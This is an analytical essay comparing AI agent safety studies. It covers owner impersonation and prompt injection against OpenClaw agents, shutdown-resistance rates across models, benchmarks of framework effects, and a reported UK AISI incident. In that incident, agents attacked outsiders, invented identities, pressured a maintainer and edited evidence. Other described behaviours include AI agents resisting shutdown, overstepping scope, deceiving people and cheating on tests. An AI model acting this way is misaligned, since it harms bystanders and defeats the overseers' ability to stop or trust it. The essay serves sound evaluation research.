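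The impersonation of Ash's owner comes closest to a controlled test. A researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel the trick worked, and Ash deleted its memory and configuration files. The model and framework were the same, so the failure probably came from what the new session lacked. It lacked both the record of the user ID and Ash's earlier suspicion of that person, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would be easy to test, but they don't report testing it.

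In the defamation case, someone used the same impersonation to order Ash to email the accusation to its contacts, and there is no comparison in which the real owner gives that order. If Ash would have obeyed the real owner too, a better identity check would protect the owner but not the person accused.

Agents on both models carried out non-owners' requests. Doug and Mira ran file commands, and Ash handed over a list of 124 emails. The behaviour is therefore not specific to one model, but it could come from a tendency both models share or from the permissive setup they ran in. Researchers could test the instructions by adding a written rule about who may give orders, and the setup by giving each sender separate permissions. Doug and Mira also responded differently to the same request to move a file. They shared a model and an owner, so the difference can't come from the model, but it might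 come from their earlier conversations or from chance.

The wording of the request made a difference in the case of the emailed Social Security number. It is unknown whether another model would have noticed the number in the email, or whether an automatic filter would have caught it.

Two failures seem to come from the deployment rather than the model's choices. In the first, an email server failed after a researcher sent more than ten attachments of about 10 MB each. Incoming mail takes up space whatever the model decides, so the storage limit is the first thing to check. (The agents also kept a growing memory file about the researcher, which did depend on the model.) In the second, an agent called Quinn had its replies cut off with an "unknown error" when it discussed Hong Kong politics or research on censorship. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the provider's online service. If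 they are right, the service made the model appear to avoid those subjects. Quinn's model, Kimi K2.5, has open weights that anyone can download and run, so a researcher could check by repeating the questions on another host.

Flux, another agent on Kimi, mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. The framework probably contributed to this confusion. Ash, which ran on the same model, correctly diagnosed the mistake from outside, so the model could recognise the problem when it saw the conversation from another position. Labelling an agent's own messages more clearly would test whether the framework contributed. In a separate experiment, a non-owner asked Ash and Flux to reply to each other, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. A limit on the number of turns would have ended the exchange, but it would not have shown whether another model would have stopped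 unprompted.

One researcher used guilt to extract concessions from Ash, which eventually agreed to leave the server. Shapira and colleagues hypothesise that training for helpfulness made this possible, but testing that would require repeating the conversation with differently trained models. They have better evidence about why Ash kept replying after announcing more than a dozen times that it would stop. It had no way to mute anyone, so each new message prompted another reply.

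In the "constitution" case, Ash saved a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit, and later followed malicious rules that the outsider added. This attack would have failed without access to an editable document, but another model with the same access might have ignored the rules.

The email wipe is similar. Ash could not have wiped the email setup without permission to change it. If Ash had also had a tool for deleting a single message, it might have used that instead, and a more cautious model might have asked the owner first. Nobody tested either change. In another case, which was mostly a success, Doug taught Mira to download research papers. Both agents ran on the same model, but only Doug had a browser installed, so a difference between them came partly from their machines.

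### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues also distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. They acknowledge that the boundary is unclear and that some problems involve both kinds of failure. For instance, engineers can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still leak secrets if it can't tell which of its channels are public.

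The red-team paper classes prompt injection as fundamental. A language model receives instructions and data together as tokens, the small units of text it processes, and the paper argues that this makes the two impossible to tell apart reliably. It calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug" that would remain even with an authentication layer. If that is right, switching to another language model or framework should not eliminate it. The study covered only two models in one framework, which is too few to test that prediction, so the claim rests on the argument about tokens.

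The argument is weakest where it moves from the model to the deployment. Its premise is about what a model can infer from its input, but a deployment also contains ordinary software that can apply exact checks. Discord gives every account a permanent ID, so a program can compare the sender's ID with the owner's before the model receives the message. A program can also block a dangerous command, whatever the model outputs. Shapira and colleagues cite the impersonation of Ash's owner as an example of the structural problem, but the remedy they propose, checking the user ID, would address much of it on Discord.

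Some failures depend on the model even when the deployment checks identity and permissions. Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise an email that contains a malicious instruction. The owner is genuine and the agent has permission to act, so the request passes an identity check. Blocking every risky action would prevent the attack, but also much of the work the owner wants done. Giving the model the result of a check helps only if the model acts on it. Biyani and colleagues let agents use an outside program to verify the signature on a request to stop. In sessions based on real developers' work, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply came after the program had confirmed that the request was genuine.

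A shared structure can't explain why models differ so much. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attack success rates differed more than tenfold between models. Biyani and colleagues hid requests to stop in files and query results that agents read during a task, and the agents had no signature check available. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. All of these models process instructions and data as tokens, which is a reason to doubt any guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in untrusted text. But how often a model obeys those instructions depends on its training, and the resulting harm depends largely on the deployment.

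### Shutdown resistance

The dispute over whether AI models resist being shut down also depends on whether the failure comes from the model or the deployment. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

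Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its problems. Palisade then reworded the instructions to specify which one took priority. Resistance fell but did not disappear. One model, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar environment at Google DeepMind and changed the instructions while keeping the model fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about it, and in 84% when told beforehand to comply. Compliance reached 100% when they made clear that shutdown took precedence and explained which command to run, and it stayed there when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced.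 The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini.

Their scoring was stricter than Palisade's. They counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately run the command that triggered the shutdown, even if it only tried to save its work first. The 93% of runs in which Gemini did not comply were therefore not all sabotage.

Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they were not instructed to allow it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs of o4-mini, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. It found no resistance in 100 runs with instructions modelled on those of Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

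| Model and study | No instruction to allow shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Palisade | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5, Palisade | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| o3, Palisade | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Rajamanoharan and Nanda | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| o4-mini, BlueDot | – | 15% | 0% |

The figures are rates of resistance, except for Gemini's, which are rates of any non-compliance. Grok 4's rate was 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", but still 67% with a milder clarification.

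Shutdown resistance depends on both the instructions and the model, and the same instruction can affect models differently. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three models in Palisade's later study resist at similar rates. A simple instruction to allow it reduces GPT-5's resistance to zero but leaves Grok 4's at 72%. Ambiguity therefore accounts for nearly all of GPT-5's resistance but much less of Grok 4's, which continued until the wording became extreme.

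Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the environment provides little evidence of a survival drive. In the control that best supports this, they kept the original instructions but asked the models to shut down after finishing the problems. All three models complied every time, which is much easier to explain if they were trying to finish the problems than if they were trying to survive. Palisade's team also said, in discussion under its own post, that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation. But resistance rose in every model Palisade tested when the model was warned that it would "never run again", which does point towards a survival drive, although Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

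A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that an explicit instruction might override a model's reasoning that staying on helps it reach its goal, without removing that reasoning. The instruction could then be masking a disposition. The replies under the post accept that a preference for avoiding shutdown might exist, but argue that this environment can't be used to detect it because instructions affect behavior so strongly. That seems right, but there is still good evidence that several of these models often keep working when a shutdown would interrupt an assigned task and the instructions don't clearly rank the two. This behavior matters to someone trying to switch off an agent, whatever the model's motive.

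Thorstad is more sceptical about generalising from Palisade's later study. That study used one kind of task with no serious harm at stake, and the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came largely from Grok 4. Biyani and colleagues have since tested a wider range of situations by inserting requests to stop into recordings of agents working on software tasks. They ran 63,000 tests across seven newer models, six wordings and three sets of tasks. Overall, the agents, which could check whether a request was genuine, failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

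Some of the remaining failures look like misread instructions. When a message said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others are harder to attribute to ambiguity. In the sessions based on developers' work, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of requests that simply said to stop now and not continue with the task.

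Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check. The non-compliance rates below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | With signature check | Without signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
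| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs with the check also named a trusted operator, reminded the agent how to verify the request, and sampled ten points in each recording for every wording, whereas the other runs sampled one. But the setup affected the models differently enough to reverse the order of two of them. Fable 5 complied more reliably than DeepSeek V4 Pro when the check was present and much less reliably when it was absent, so which of them is more disposed to resist shutdown depends on the setup.

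A low rate of non-compliance can also mean that a model obeys requests it should ignore. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4.0% of genuine requests but obeyed most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. If an agent can't verify who is asking, there may be no level of obedience that suits both situations. In that case, a deployer would gain more from adding a way to verify requests than from looking for a more obedient model.

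## What happens when only the model or only the framework is changed

In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, adding a signature check changed which of two models was more obedient. Four experiments from 2026 allow a similar comparison for the framework, but their results seem to conflict. In one, the framework accounted for almost none of the variation in safety scores, while in another, one kind of attack succeeded eight times as often after a change of framework.

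Let Y(A, 1) be the failure rate of model A in framework 1. The interaction between two models and two frameworks is

[Y(A, 2) − Y(A, 1)] − [Y(B, 2) − Y(B, 1)]

Each bracket is the effect of changing the framework for one model, so the interaction is zero if the two effects are equal. Calculating the interaction requires all four rates. An experiment that runs several models in one framework but only one of them in other frameworks can measure the effect of each change from a single starting point, but not the interaction.

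### Claude Sonnet on three frameworks

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 test cases, guided by those in *Agents of Chaos*, about an assistant with access to a person's work files, email and command line. The attacker plants malicious material in one of three places: a skill file that the agent treats as operating instructions, an email that appears to come from a colleague, or a web page. The cases cover five professional settings, such as finance and law, with eight cases for each combination of setting and channel. The user, unaware of the attack, works with the agent for 64 turns, and the agent encounters the planted material at around turn 46. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action, for example by copying a secret into a draft email. The study ran each model on each case three times and counted the majority outcome.

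On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1. The prompts, tools and cases were the same, so these differences come from the models. With 120 cases per model, the 35-point gap between Sonnet and GPT-5.1 has a margin of error of about 12 points. In one case, a script secretly overwrote a configuration file. GPT-5.1 noticed nothing, Gemini noticed the changed values but blamed a data-entry error, and Sonnet traced them to the script and refused to use them.

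Wei and colleagues then ran Sonnet on Nanobot, a lightweight framework, and on NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with a sandbox and controls on network access.

| Framework | Skill files | Emails | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

They conclude that safety is a property of the model and framework together. The 8.6-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot is weak evidence for that because it is within sampling error. If both frameworks ran 120 cases, the standard error of the gap is √(0.400 × 0.600/120 + 0.486 × 0.514/120), or 6.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 points in Nanobot's favour to 21 points in OpenClaw's.

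This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If the same cases ran on both frameworks, a paired comparison could be more precise, but it requires the number of cases that changed outcome in each direction, which the paper does not give. A net change of ten cases in 120 would be statistically significant only if about 26 or fewer cases changed outcome in total.

Nanobot and NemoClaw also may not have received all 120 cases. With 40 cases per channel, every single-channel percentage should be a multiple of 2.5. All of OpenClaw's are, but Nanobot's 33.3% on one channel would mean 13.3 successes out of 40, which is impossible. The Nanobot and NemoClaw figures do fit 24 cases per channel, with 12, 15 and 8 successes on Nanobot and 14, 14 and 5 on NemoClaw. These add up to 35 and 33 out of 72, which match the published overall rates. If Nanobot received only 72 cases, the interval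 for the gap widens to between −6 and +23 points.

The paper reports 2,520 runs in total, which is exactly seven combinations of model and framework, times 120 cases, times three runs. That total rules out smaller samples, such as the 24 cases per channel that three of the five professional settings would supply. The odd percentages also fit 120 individual runs per channel, which would mean that the paper counts majority outcomes for OpenClaw and individual runs for the other two frameworks. The three overall rates would then not be strictly comparable. They would not be strictly comparable with only three settings either, because the comparison would mix the effect of the framework with the effect of the setting, and attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in the infrastructure cases as in the legal ones.

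Wei and colleagues put more weight on a change in which attack channel worked better. On OpenClaw, skill files worked better than emails by 10 points, while on Nanobot emails worked better by 12.5. The interaction between framework and attack channel is therefore 22.5 points, but with 24 cases per channel on Nanobot, its margin of error is about 35 points. The experiment cannot measure an interaction between framework and model because only Sonnet ran on more than one framework.

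NemoClaw's sandbox did not lower the attack success rate, perhaps because copying a secret into a draft counts as a success whether or not the draft can leave the machine. Changes to the workspace had a larger effect. In eight cases with five planted secrets each, Sonnet leaked all 40 secrets when the files named the user's colleagues, and 19 when job titles replaced the names. According to the paper, this was because Sonnet could no longer match the sender of the malicious email to someone it knew from the files. Eight cases is a small sample, but the drop from 100% to 47.5% suggests that rates can vary widely even when the model, framework and attack stay the same.

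### Kimi K2.5 in two products

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products derived from it. Their 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the destruction of data. They ran OpenClaw with two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2.5, also uses it in its KimiClaw service. The table shows successful attacks in some categories.

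| Category | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Resource development (obtaining attack tools) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Credential access (finding passwords and keys) | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
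| All 13 categories | 40 of 205 | 50 of 205 | 84 of 205 |

With Kimi K2.5 as the model, the success rate for lateral movement was 8.33% in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between two samples of 12 about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because lateral movement was singled out from 13 categories after the results were known. The overall difference is better supported, with a rate of 41% in KimiClaw and 24% in OpenClaw, a gap of 17 points with a margin of error of about 9. Changing the model within OpenClaw changed the overall rate by only 5 points, which is within sampling error.

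Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two products to the framework layer, including more permissive behaviour at runtime. But KimiClaw is OpenClaw with an added web interface and plug-in, with terminal sessions, file transfer and scheduled tasks, and Moonshot offers it as a cloud service. The web interface also has a keyword filter that rejects messages containing sensitive terms, such as the path of the system's password file, before they reach OpenClaw. The filter might explain why credential access and exfiltration succeeded less often and lateral movement more often. If so, Kimi K2.5 never received some of the requests, and the lower success rates don't show how it would have responded to them.

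The test machines may also have differed. The paper does not report matching the two products' networks, permissions or tools, and an agent can't spread to neighbouring servers if it can't reach any. It also doesn't define a successful attack. One of its examples of successful lateral movement in KimiClaw is an attempt to log in to other servers, so attempts may have counted as successes. The comparison is good evidence that switching between the products changes an owner's risk even when the model stays the same, but it does not identify which of the changes is responsible.

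The paper's overall ranking of the six products is harder to interpret because most of them ran on different models. QClaw, with an attack success rate of 55%, used Claude Sonnet 4, and AutoClaw, at 50%, used GLM-4.6V. The OpenClaw column in that ranking used GPT-5.4 mini, so it differs from the KimiClaw column in both model and product. Nobody ran GPT-5.4 mini in KimiClaw, so the interaction between model and product again can't be calculated.

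### Eight models on three frameworks

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of eight models and three frameworks on the same tasks, running each task in a fresh container with working tools. The tasks covered four kinds of threat: malicious requests from the user, instructions hidden in outside content, contaminated memory, and skills with harmful code hidden in their scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the full record of each run. On most tasks, 60% of the score depends on whether harm occurred, 20% on whether the agent recognised the threat, and 20% on whether it completed the legitimate part of the work. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

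| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | NanoClaw | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 | 55.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 7.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.5 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 3.7 |
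| Average | 51.8 | 50.4 | 52.3 | |

The frameworks' averages are almost equal, so no framework is safer in general. When the framework changed from OpenClaw to Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 15.2 points and GLM-5 gained 9.4, an interaction of 24.6 points between model and framework. The other six models moved by less than 5 points, some up and some down.

Li and colleagues emphasise the largest shift, which was 15 points. Half of the models moved by less than 4 points across all three frameworks, and some of those small movements may be noise. The researchers repeated the benchmark four times for GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 and describe the variation between runs as small. They did not repeat it for DeepSeek, which had the largest shift.

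From the transcripts, they trace part of DeepSeek's drop to Hermes's stricter tool permissions. DeepSeek tends to explore by trying out tools, and on Hermes those calls failed earlier and left more tasks incomplete. This makes the drop less alarming, since unfinished work lowers the score even when nothing harmful happens. But it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Completing legitimate work counts for 20% of the score on three of the four kinds of threat and for nothing on the other. DeepSeek averaged about 65 on this measure on OpenClaw, so even a fall to zero would account for only about 10 of the 15 points.

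The effect of a safeguard can also depend on the model. In a separate test on OpenClaw, Li and colleagues added a security plug-in called SecureClaw, which raised the score of Qwen3.5-397B by 4.1 points and lowered that of MiniMax-M2.5 by 3.6.

### Failures without an attacker

The same benchmark includes 55 tasks with no attacker. The user makes an ordinary request, but the obvious shortcut is unsafe, for instance because the request is ambiguous or involves an irreversible operation whose scope the user has left unclear. A safe agent would look more closely, narrow the action or ask the user.

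Li and colleagues gave these tasks to twelve models on OpenClaw. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 20.0% (11 of 55 tasks) for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8% (34 of 55) for GLM-4.7-Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 30.9% and Kimi K2.5 at 50.9%. The gap between the best and worst models is far larger than sampling error would produce. The figure for Opus 4.6 needs some caution because the model judged its own runs. This problem does not affect the comparison of frameworks, which included no Claude models.

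These results matter for red-teaming because a failure during an attack is not always due to the attack. When an agent wipes its email setup at a stranger's request, part of the cause may be a tendency to take drastic action, which its owner could also have triggered by accident. Red-teamers can check for this tendency by giving the agent similar tasks without an attacker. The researchers ran the 55 tasks only on OpenClaw, so it is unknown how much another framework would change these rates, for example by asking for confirmation before a deletion.

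### Six models answering the same questions in four ways

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports the largest of the four experiments, with 60,112 scored evaluations in the revised version of October 2026. Six models answered 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test for social bias, for belief in common misconceptions, for refusing the right requests, and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. Each model answered in four ways:

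- directly, with one call to the model
- in a ReAct loop, where the model can reason, call a simple tool such as a calculator, and read the result
- with a critic, where a second call to the same model reviews the first answer
- by map-reduce, where the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results

A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, and another AI model judged the refusals. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

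Compared with direct answers, the ReAct loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average. Gringras had decided in advance to treat effects within 2 points as equivalent to none. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The type of framework explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

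The scores of individual models changed much more. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8, an interaction of 35.6 points. With about 500 questions in each condition, sampling error accounts for at most about 6 points of either change.

Gringras traced part of the effect of map-reduce to lost answer options. When the model splits up a multiple-choice question, it usually drops the options. Each part then goes to a "worker" call that treats it as an open question, and the options return only in the final step. The form of a question affects the score. Asking the same sycophancy questions in open form instead of multiple choice raised the average score by 19.6 points, although different scoring methods account for some of that. In a follow-up, Gringras gave three workers the whole question and combined their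 answers. The models then gave a safe answer to 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions, the same number as when they answered directly.

So the average effect of map-reduce may come less from having several steps than from losing information between them. But losing the answer options doesn't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions on the sycophancy questions. An open format raised scores on average, which fits Llama's improvement but not Opus's decline.

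These are also very simple frameworks. The models had no mailbox, no files to delete and no attacker. In the ReAct condition they could use tools, but only 3,517 of the 14,441 records with the relevant data contain a tool call. Without one, the loop ended after a single answer. The finding that ReAct makes almost no difference therefore comes largely from runs that resembled a direct answer with a longer prompt. It gives little reason to think that connecting a model to email and a command line would be equally harmless. Gringras also discloses a possible conflict in the design, because Opus 4.6 was both the main model used to build the evaluation software and one of the six models tested.

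### Small averages and large shifts

A framework can explain 0.5% of the variation and still matter. Each answer in Gringras's study is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation lies between individual answers. If three-quarters of all answers are safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. If direct answering is compared with three other ways of answering that score 0.8, 0.8 and 7.3 points lower, the variance among the four averages is only about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of 0.19. Yet a drop of 7.3 points means about one more unsafe answer in every 14, which many deployers would want to know about.

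The 15.1% for benchmarks also needs careful interpretation, because some tests are harder than others. On the sycophancy questions, models answering directly gave the desired answer only 33.8% of the time, by far the lowest rate of the four benchmarks. The benchmark therefore explains a lot of the variation in scores, but that does not mean a deployer could make an agent safer by choosing a different benchmark.

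Averages also hide effects that point in opposite directions. If a study included only Opus and Llama, the mean effect of map-reduce on sycophancy would be a gain of 1 point, although each model changed by at least 16 points. The averages across OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw are nearly equal for the same reason: DeepSeek's loss and GLM-5's gain mostly offset each other. A framework can therefore make a large difference to one model even when frameworks make little difference on average. A company that runs one model needs to know how the framework affects that model, which the average can't show.

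The four experiments also compare different kinds of things as frameworks. NemoClaw is OpenClaw with a sandbox, and KimiClaw is OpenClaw inside a commercial service. Hermes and NanoClaw are separate agent frameworks, while map-reduce is a way of dividing up a question. The outcomes also differ, and include completed attacks, a composite score that rewards useful work, and the share of safe answers in a quiz. So it would be a mistake to pool the results into one typical framework effect, or to rank the 0.5% against the eightfold increase in lateral movement. The difficulties of comparing attack success rates across studies apply here too.

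The evidence for an interaction between model and framework is therefore uneven. Li and colleagues and Gringras each tested every model with every framework, and both found an interaction. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it was large for a few models and small for most. The evidence is strongest in Gringras's experiment, which has large samples but uses the tasks that least resemble an agent's work. The comparison of OpenClaw with KimiClaw shows that changing the whole product can change the risk, and Sonnet's results on three frameworks are compatible with no framework effect.

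### What a study of one framework allows one to infer

A comparison of models in one framework can be sound for that framework, as it is for Sonnet and GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw. Whether it holds on other frameworks depends partly on the size of the gap. Li and colleagues tested eight models, which form 28 pairs. Seven pairs change order between OpenClaw and Hermes, five of them involving DeepSeek, and three change order between OpenClaw and NanoClaw. GLM-5 came first and GLM-4.7-Flash last on all three frameworks, but the order in between was less stable. For example, DeepSeek led Qwen3.5-35B by 13.5 points on OpenClaw and trailed it by 1.4 on Hermes. A 10-point lead on one framework may therefore not hold on another.

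A study of one framework cannot show how much of a failure rate is due to that framework, or even whether changing it would help. The same change can move failure rates in opposite directions for different models, as it did for DeepSeek and GLM-5.

*Agents of Chaos* is a study of this kind, with two models on OpenClaw. One of them, Kimi K2.5, has also been tested on other frameworks. Its scores of 49.2, 51.2 and 52.4 on the three frameworks give no sign that its weakness to these attacks is peculiar to OpenClaw, and attacks on it succeeded more often in KimiClaw. Replacing OpenClaw alone would therefore probably not have made the Kimi agents safe. There is no comparable evidence for the other model, Claude Opus 4.6, because Li and colleagues ran it only on OpenClaw and Gringras tested it on quiz questions.

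None of the four experiments reproduced the situation behind many of the *Agents of Chaos* failures, in which a non-owner gives an agent orders in a chat that also includes the agent's owner. Frameworks may differ more there than in these tests, because a framework controls whose messages reach the model and how each sender is identified. Testing this would require running the same conversations with at least two models, each on at least two frameworks, with the same permissions throughout.

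## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident: one setup, seven models

*Agents of Chaos* has no count of attempts and no fair comparison between its two models. An unplanned incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, provides some of each. In July 2026, AISI was running seven models through the same hacking exercises to measure their skill when some of the agents began attacking people who had nothing to do with the exercises.

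### What happened

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes tests on two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. AISI ran the exercise 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

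On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour and then reviewed the records. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

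In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that it had wrongly connected with the exercise. It invented identities to vouch for the code and pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

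OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token left in public by another lab's agent, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The server never worked as intended.

AISI lists several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but nobody had told them how they could use the internet. The misconfiguration cannot be the whole cause, because in some runs an agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

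### Counting runs

Ten of the 122 runs were affected, a rate of 8.2% with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. That rate is an average over seven models that behaved differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the affected runs were from Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other six models.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
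|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

Mythos 5 had more than a third of the runs, which pushed the average up to 8.2%. If AISI had given each model the same number of runs and the rates had stayed the same, the average would have been 3.4%. The average therefore depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models as well as on how the models behaved.

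The clean record of the other five models is also only limited evidence that they misbehave less often than Mythos 5. If AISI split their 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without incident about 12% of the time.

The 17 actions came from only nine of the 43 runs, so dividing 17 by 43 does not show that Mythos 5 fails 40% of the time. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity. That agent's fake identities, messages and cover-up were all part of the same plan to get its code accepted. The number of actions indicates how far the plan went, but adds little about how often a new run would produce such an action.

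Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of another lab's token shows that this could happen across models too. One early failure may have made later ones more likely, so the intervals in the table are too narrow.

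This matters most for the comparison between models. If the runs were independent and the two models equally likely to misbehave, a split at least as lopsided as nine against one would occur about 2% of the time. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently exposed attack tools to the internet in the same way as GPT-5.6 Sol. If, pessimistically, these were Mythos 5's only independent failures, the comparison would be four of 43 against one of 35, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The counts suggest a real difference between the two models, but they need support from other evidence.

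### The setup or the model

*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post written the day after AISI's disclosure, emphasises the setup. Willison, a software developer, was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. Given that, and with the classifiers switched off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". This assumes that a capable agent ordered to break into something will try any open route. If so, the people who left the routes open should have expected the attacks.

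AISI had some warning. A week before the incident, it published a study of cheating in its cyber tests, meaning attempts to reach the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models cheated. According to a Chinese press account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), one model kept trying a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems.

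The open setup explains how agents could reach real people, and why models from two companies did so. It does not explain why 112 runs under the same permissive conditions stayed within bounds, or why Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten that didn't. Willison's post does not address either question, and calling the attacks predictable is compatible with one model being much more prone to them.

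The case for blaming the model starts from that gap. If all the models faced the same exercises, prompts and permissions, a difference in their behaviour must come from the models or from chance. But some runs had misconfigured prompts, and the comparison could be unfair if Mythos 5 received more than its share of them. The argument also explains only why the models behaved differently. Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without internet access, whatever its tendencies.

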